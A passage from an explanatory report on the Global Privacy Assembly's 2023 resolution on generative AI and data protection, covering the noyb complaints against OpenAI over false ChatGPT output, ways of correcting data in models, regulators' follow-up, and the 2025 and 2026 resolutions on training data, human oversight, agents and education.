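OpenAI said publicly that the Holmen complaint concerned an older version of ChatGPT and that online search had since improved accuracy (Davies, 2025, *OpenAI faces European privacy complaint*). In *AI hallucinations* (2025), noyb accepts that ChatGPT no longer calls Holmen a murderer, but argues that the false data may still be in the system and that the GDPR applies to data a company holds internally as much as to data it shows.

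Neither complaint has led to a decision. noyb's list of cases, *Artificial Intelligence*, shows the first as pending after two years and five months. The log in noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* records that the Austrian authority tried conciliation without success and that the case moved to Ireland, where a complaints unit took it up in January 2025. The Irish authority now also leads on the Holmen complaint, which noyb still listed as pending in November 2026, with no new entry since June 2025.

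The Irish authority may first have to decide whether an invented claim is personal data at all. Meyerdierks and Jansen, in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (October 2026), argue that this depends on whether the claim appears factual or fictional. The Holmen story would count as personal data under that test because it reads like a news report. The Assembly evidently saw no difficulty here, since the resolution's accuracy principle mentions false information "including personal data".

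If he has a right to correction, the next problem is how OpenAI could deliver it.

A company can filter a model's answers before users see them and block the false claim. OpenAI's removal procedure also aims to keep information out of ChatGPT's answers. Applicants send proof of identity, links to the chats and their reasons, and OpenAI weighs their privacy against freedom of expression and the public interest. It does not investigate disputed facts independently, which is awkward for someone in Holmen's position, who has no court judgment to prove that a trial never took place. A filter is quick, but a differently worded question may get past it, and blocking a name also affects everyone else who has that name. It may also remove the answer when the person asked for a correct one.

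The model itself stays the same. In tests on books, Cooper and colleagues showed that a model had memorised passages that no feasible number of queries would produce. Personal data could likewise remain in a model without any user ever seeing it, which is what noyb objects to.

The developer can delete the data and retrain the model without it. noyb considers this the only way to be certain that a false output is gone, although its complaint asks for much less. Retraining a large model for one person would be prohibitively expensive, so a developer would realistically collect such requests until the next version. Retraining might not even help Holmen. Meyerdierks and Jansen point out that hallucinations are new content, not copies of incorrect training data. If no web page called him a murderer, there is no page to delete, and the next model could invent something else.

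**Machine unlearning** is a family of methods for changing a finished model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. It takes less computing than retraining but can damage related knowledge. An invented story again has no source to unlearn, though the developer can train the model against that particular answer, which is close to the fine-tuning that noyb requested. It is also hard to prove to a regulator that unlearning has worked because, as Cooper and colleagues stress, failing to extract a text is not evidence that the model hasn't memorised it.

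A filter combined with fine-tuning is probably the best a company can do at present about an invented claim. For a real phone number, the developer should also delete the number from the dataset before training the next model. The resolution would allow either approach, since it calls only for "appropriate technical and organisational measures".

The resolution does not settle whether technical difficulty excuses a failure to correct personal data. OpenAI considers correction requests in light of the law and "the technical capabilities of our models". The EDPS guidance, as the National Law Review summarises it, instead expects the organisation to make correction and removal possible even for data hidden inside an AI system. The EDPS has the better argument in principle, because otherwise a company could escape the duty by building a system that it cannot correct. But if a regulator ordered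 a perfect correction today, nobody would know how to verify it.

### Accountability, and who is supposed to do what

Under the ninth principle, companies must be able to prove that they comply with the law. They should give authorities technical documentation throughout the life of a system, covering how the model works, what data they trained it on and its likely effects on privacy. They should also let outside auditors assess how the model works, test its answers for errors and bias, and recommend improvements. The resolution does not specify who chooses or pays the auditors, or whether anyone publishes the results. The requirement to document how the model works is also hard to meet, since developers can describe a model's design and training but often cannot explain why it gave a particular answer.

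The principle also requires companies to identify clearly who is responsible for what along the supply chain, but the rest of the document does little to help them. Across all nine principles, only four duties fall on a single actor. Developers must establish that a system is legal and safe, and must not make premature claims about accuracy. Providers must inform deployers about risks, and deployers must explain the training data. Nearly all the other duties fall on "developers, providers and deployers" together.

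| Duty in principles 5 to 9 | Who has it under the resolution | Who can actually do it |
|---|---|---|
| Explain how training data was gathered | Deployer | Developer |
| Tell people that a system helps decide about them | All three | Deployer |
| Prevent extraction of training data | All three | Developer, and whoever runs the model |
| Assess a new function | All three | Whoever adds it |
| Correct or erase data inside the model | All three | Developer |
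| Open the model to external auditors | All three | Developer, or a provider with full access |

One advantage of shared duties is that a person who finds a false claim in a bank's chatbot can complain without first working out who built the model. European law has a similar rule for companies that jointly decide how to use personal data, and noyb relied on it in the Holmen case to direct its complaint at a single OpenAI company. But if all three companies must correct an error, each can wait for the others. Contracts that the person affected has usually never seen then decide who acts. For example, OpenAI's agreements with its business customers, not its European privacy policy, cover the content it processes for them.

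Responsibility can be unclear even within one corporate group. noyb's complaint for Holmen has twelve numbered paragraphs on which OpenAI company is responsible and which country's authority should handle the case, and three on how the false murder story breached the GDPR.

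## How was it received, and what did regulators do with it?

The resolution drew little public debate. The French authority published an account of the Bermuda meeting. Privacy lawyers such as Necz wrote summaries, mostly for companies that wanted to know what regulators would expect of them.

Industry, campaign groups and scholars have published little criticism of the resolution. The disputes over scraping and legitimate interest were about European documents. noyb attacked the Digital Omnibus, and EPIC and Privacy World commented on the EDPB's draft guidelines. Critics had more reason to focus on the EDPB, because changing its guidelines affects how authorities with the power to fine companies interpret the GDPR, whereas changing the resolution would have no legal effect. Companies also had little reason to object to a text that so often defers to local law. The scarcity of criticism is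 therefore weak evidence of agreement.

The authorities' own promises are a better test, starting with the interim report that they had agreed to consider.

### The 2024 survey

In 2024 the AI working group surveyed its members about their work on generative AI, particularly how they were implementing the resolution. According to the resulting report, the Global Privacy Assembly's *Interim report on the work conducted by the AIWG members*, 16 authorities in 13 jurisdictions answered, a modest response from a group that had 40 members in 2023. The respondents included only nine of the resolution's 19 co-sponsors and no authority from the EU, although the report also covers guidance from France and the EDPS.

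The answers contain little about implementation. Kenya, which did not co-sponsor the resolution, gives the most direct one. Its data protection commissioner advises organisations that use generative AI to follow existing international standards, "notably the GPA resolution". An international text may be most useful to an authority that has not written its own detailed AI guidance. But Kenya's entry is a single sentence and cites no document, so it is unclear how many Kenyan organisations have received this advice.

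Other authorities checked their existing guidance against the nine principles. New Zealand reported that its guidance covers every principle except the rights of data subjects, though a separate statement from June 2023 partly fills that gap by telling organisations to develop procedures for giving people access to their data. Korea reported full coverage, and Guernsey wrote that its guidance touches on all the key principles. Japan listed seven, leaving out security and accountability. All four had published their guidance before October 2023, so the overlap shows only that regulators already shared these principles.

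The follow-up after 2024 is less clear. The Global Privacy Assembly's *AIWG Annual Report 2025* (2025) again lists an interim report on generative AI, this time for the Seoul meeting in September 2025. Either the group planned a second report or it carried over an old entry. The group also wanted to explore how authorities can audit AI systems, but nobody had yet taken the lead. This is the more serious problem, because an authority that cannot audit a model has to take much of a company's technical documentation on trust.

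### Guidance before and after October 2023

Much of the work in the 2024 report is older than the resolution, which therefore cannot have caused it.

| Authority | Before the resolution | After the resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | General AI guidance (2021) | Framework for organisations that buy and use AI (June 2024) |
| Guernsey | AI guidance (May 2023) | |
| Japan | Notice to OpenAI and guidance for users of generative AI (June 2023) | |
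| New Zealand | Statement (June 2023) and guidance (September 2023) | |
| South Korea | Policy direction on personal data and AI (August 2023) | Recommendations to six companies (March 2024), guideline on public data (July 2024) |
| Canada | | Joint principles (December 2023) |
| EDPS | | Guidance for EU institutions (June 2024), revised in 2025 |
| France | | Questions and answers on using generative AI (July 2024) |

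The Canadian principles on generative AI closely resemble the resolution, but shared authorship explains the similarity at least as well as influence does. Canada's federal, provincial and territorial privacy commissioners published the principles only weeks after the Bermuda meeting. Like the resolution, they have nine main headings, and they address organisations "developing, providing or using" generative AI, which is close to the resolution's developers, providers and deployers. But several of the headings, such as "legal authority and consent" and "appropriate purposes", come from Canadian privacy law. The federal commissioner had also co-sponsored the resolution and joined the G7 statement in June, and his office was probably working on the principles before the Bermuda vote.

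The EDPS is the regulator most likely to have acted on the resolution. It sponsored the text and could turn the principles into practical advice for the EU institutions it supervises. Its June 2024 guidance covers lawfulness, minimisation, accuracy, transparency, individual rights and security, among other topics. The EDPS described this guidance as a first version and replaced it in 2025 with the more detailed one discussed earlier. But the guidance interprets the data protection regulation that applies to EU institutions, so the EDPS would presumably have needed to write something similar without the resolution.

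South Korea went beyond guidance. Its Personal Information Protection Commission inspected six companies that develop large language models or offer services based on them: OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and the Korean firms Naver and Wrtn Technologies. It did so pre-emptively, to find problems before they caused harm. In March 2024 it recommended that the companies:

- protect identification numbers and credit card details in training data better
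- tell users if people review what they type, and why, and let them choose how the company uses their data
- set up a way to respond quickly when someone discovers a security flaw

All three recommendations fit the resolution's principles on minimisation, transparency and security, and are much easier to check than the principles. An inspector can find out whether a company tells its users about human review, but may struggle to settle whether its transparency is adequate. The 2024 report does not indicate when the inspection began or whether the resolution influenced it.

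Some authorities also helped organisations before any problem arose. The French authority supported eight AI projects in public services over several months, and Ontario's commissioner held non-binding consultations with a few public institutions that wanted to deploy generative AI. The authorities found that this long contact taught them how the organisations worked and gave them concrete cases on which to base their interpretation of the law. They also noticed that organisations often struggled to understand the technology itself.

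### The cases against OpenAI

Most of the enforcement described in the 2024 report had also begun before the Bermuda meeting. In 2023 the Korean commission fined OpenAI 3.6 million won, about €2,400, for failing to report a data breach in its payment system. It also found problems with consent, transparency and parental permission for children under 14. That August, the data protection authorities of Latin America, Spain and Portugal started a coordinated action on ChatGPT through their Ibero-American Network.

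In Canada, the federal, Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta privacy commissioners opened a joint investigation of ChatGPT in spring 2023, after a complaint that OpenAI had collected, used and disclosed personal information without consent. The investigation was still running when the working group reported in autumn 2024.

The EU authorities had to divide the work. Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop mechanism, the authority of the country where a company has its main European base leads on cross-border cases. OpenAI had no such base until 15 February 2024, when its Irish company became one. The Irish authority therefore mainly handles conduct after that date, which is why both noyb complaints ended up there. Each national authority kept its own powers over earlier conduct, and the authorities coordinated through an EDPB task force.

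That left Italy free to finish the case it had opened with its temporary ban. In December 2024 the Italian authority fined OpenAI €15 million, more than 6,000 times the Korean fine. It found, among other things, that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis, which is almost exactly what the resolution's first principle prohibits. But the decision rested on the GDPR and concerned conduct that predated the resolution. OpenAI challenged the fine, and a court in Rome appears to have annulled it in March 2026. If so, the most prominent attempt to punish a developer over training data has failed, at least at first instance.

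The authorities kept their promise to coordinate, mostly through existing bodies. The EU authorities worked within the EDPB, the Ibero-American ones within their network, and the Canadian commissioners with each other. The 2024 report does not mention a joint case across these groups. Separate cases may be reasonable, because a Canadian and a French authority apply different statutes and often cannot share confidential files freely. But several authorities have had to ask the same company much the same questions.

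Joint statements are easier. In February 2026, *International Data Protection Authorities Issue Joint Statement on Privacy Risks* (2026), from Malta's regulator, the IDPC, announced that 61 authorities had agreed on a text about AI systems that create realistic images and videos of identifiable people without their knowledge and consent. The authorities were especially worried about harm to children. The 2023 resolution used only "should" in its wording on deepfakes.

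Generative AI was only part of the authorities' work on AI. Some respondents to the 2024 survey said that most complaints about AI systems concerned facial recognition.

### Seoul, September 2025: a resolution on training data

The Assembly returned to the subject at its 2025 meeting in Seoul with its *Resolution on the collection, use and disclosure of personal data*, which covers the training of AI models, including pre-training (the first and largest stage) and fine-tuning. Australia's regulator sponsored it with 15 co-sponsors. Seven of these 16 authorities had also backed the 2023 resolution, including those of France, Italy and Canada. The Irish authority joined this time, which matters because it is the lead EU regulator for many of the large technology companies. The authorities of Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the host country, South Korea, are not among the sponsors.

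The authorities cite the 2023 resolution by name and repeat, nearly word for word, its claim that existing law applies. They list eight principles instead of nine, mainly because they combine accountability and privacy by design, and the details of the principles differ more than their headings do.

| Topic | 2023 resolution | 2025 resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Publicly available data | Needs a legal basis too | Being public does not supply a lawful basis, and people's reasonable expectations always count |
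| Limiting collection to what is needed | "Should" | "Must" |
| Need for personal data in training | The purpose must require it | Consider whether training is possible without it |
| Explaining the training data | Deployers must | Developers and deployers must, including sources and retention periods |
| Accuracy of training data | Companies must filter out false information | Developers must take reasonable steps |
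| Impact assessment | At every stage | One way to show compliance in high-risk projects |

The clearest improvement is the sentence on public data, which now reads that public availability "does not automatically imply a lawful basis". In 2023 the authorities required a legal basis for such data but left open whether its being public could help to provide one. They have also made people's reasonable expectations part of the test for lawfulness, where previously these came under purpose limitation. This helps critics of scraping, since someone who posted on a gardening forum in 2009 could hardly have expected a company to train a chatbot on the post. The word "automatically" still leaves developers room to argue that their own scraping is lawful.

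The new question about training without personal data supports the stricter reading of minimisation. A developer can no longer just assert that a general chatbot needs all data, because it should first consider whether the model could do without personal data. However, the authorities only ask developers to consider this, and a developer could do so briefly and decide against it. Developers and regulators will argue about how much worse a model may become before personal data counts as necessary, because the authorities did not specify this.

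The 2025 transparency principle requires developers as well as deployers to explain the training data, which corrects an apparent drafting error in the 2023 resolution. The 2025 text also mentions "distilling" data from AI models without an appropriate legal basis, a practice missing from the nine principles. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on an existing model's answers, and any personal data in those answers can pass into the new model.

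The authorities weakened other parts of the 2023 resolution. They replaced filtering out all false information with taking reasonable steps towards accuracy, which a developer can actually do. They also dropped the energy targets, the requirement that a system be "safe" and the ban on systems that could lead to unethical treatment. The later text's narrower subject explains some of these changes, but the text is also better without the dropped passages, because they strayed furthest from data protection law.

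Individual rights still apply only "where provided by law". The authorities list access and deletion, and they add the right to object, which was not on the 2023 list. They no longer name correction, although the general reference to other data protection rights still covers it. Someone in Holmen's position gets less help from this text than from the earlier one, which is odd after two years of complaints about false answers.

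The document's last sentence records the FTC's abstention without giving a reason. The Assembly records dissent only on request, so the FTC probably wanted its position to be visible. That makes the recorded abstention a stronger signal than the FTC's absence from the co-sponsors in 2023.

In one unusually frank recital, the authorities contrast their "constrained resources" with those of the companies they supervise. This gap probably explains more about the slow follow-through since 2023 than any disagreement over principles.

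### Seoul's companion resolution on human oversight

At the same meeting, members adopted the Global Privacy Assembly's *Resolution on meaningful human oversight of decisions involving AI systems* (2025), which the Canadian commissioner submitted for the AI working group. It gives a test for whether human involvement is real, which the 2023 resolution lacked.

The Future of Privacy Forum explains that the authorities distinguish human review, which may happen only after a decision, from oversight, which can take place throughout the process. Oversight is meaningful if the person has real control over the decision, a clear role, enough knowledge and resources, and the chance to step in at the right time. A bank clerk who signs every loan refusal that a system proposes would not be providing meaningful oversight if the bank gave her two minutes per case or no power to overrule the system. Employers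 should also judge overseers on whether they carried out the oversight, regardless of how the decision turned out. This is sensible because a clerk who is held responsible for every bad loan will soon start agreeing with the system to avoid blame.

The Future of Privacy Forum sees a shift in the 2025 resolutions from broad statements on AI to specific problems. It also points out that they mention neither regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision, nor the political push to simplify regulation. Two months later, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus.

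### Brussels, November 2026: agents and schools

Limited resources were again on the agenda when the 48th Assembly met in Brussels from 16 to 19 November 2026. Before the meeting, *개보위, 글로벌 프라이버시 리더십 발휘* (방, 2026) reported that the Korean commission had organised a session on data protection authorities in the AI era and would propose ways to strengthen regulators in emerging countries. *ODPA at Global Privacy Assembly* (Guernsey Press, 2026) describes a panel on how new and smaller authorities can be effective, with speakers from Brazil, East Africa and Korea.

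Members adopted a resolution on agentic AI. CNIL's *AI and Education*, published on 3 December, lists that resolution among the meeting's results but gives only its subject. Parts of the 2023 resolution already suit AI agents, such as its security rule for systems with access to external data and its call for a new impact assessment after each major change in function.

National authorities were working on agents at the same time. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner published guidance on them in August, according to PCPD's *Privacy Commissioner’s Office (1) Follows up on Three Cases* (2026). The Irish authority issued its statement about private messages two weeks after the Brussels meeting.

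The CNIL describes the resolution on AI in education in more detail. The resolution's eleven principles include many from 2023, such as a legal basis, limited purposes, accuracy, security, privacy by design and individual rights. The child's best interests come first. Roles and responsibilities now have their own principle, and another covers procurement and data processing agreements, which set out what a supplier may do with a school's data. The latter is more useful to a school than the 2023 resolution's shared duties for "developers, providers and deployers", because a school has most influence over a supplier before signing the contract.
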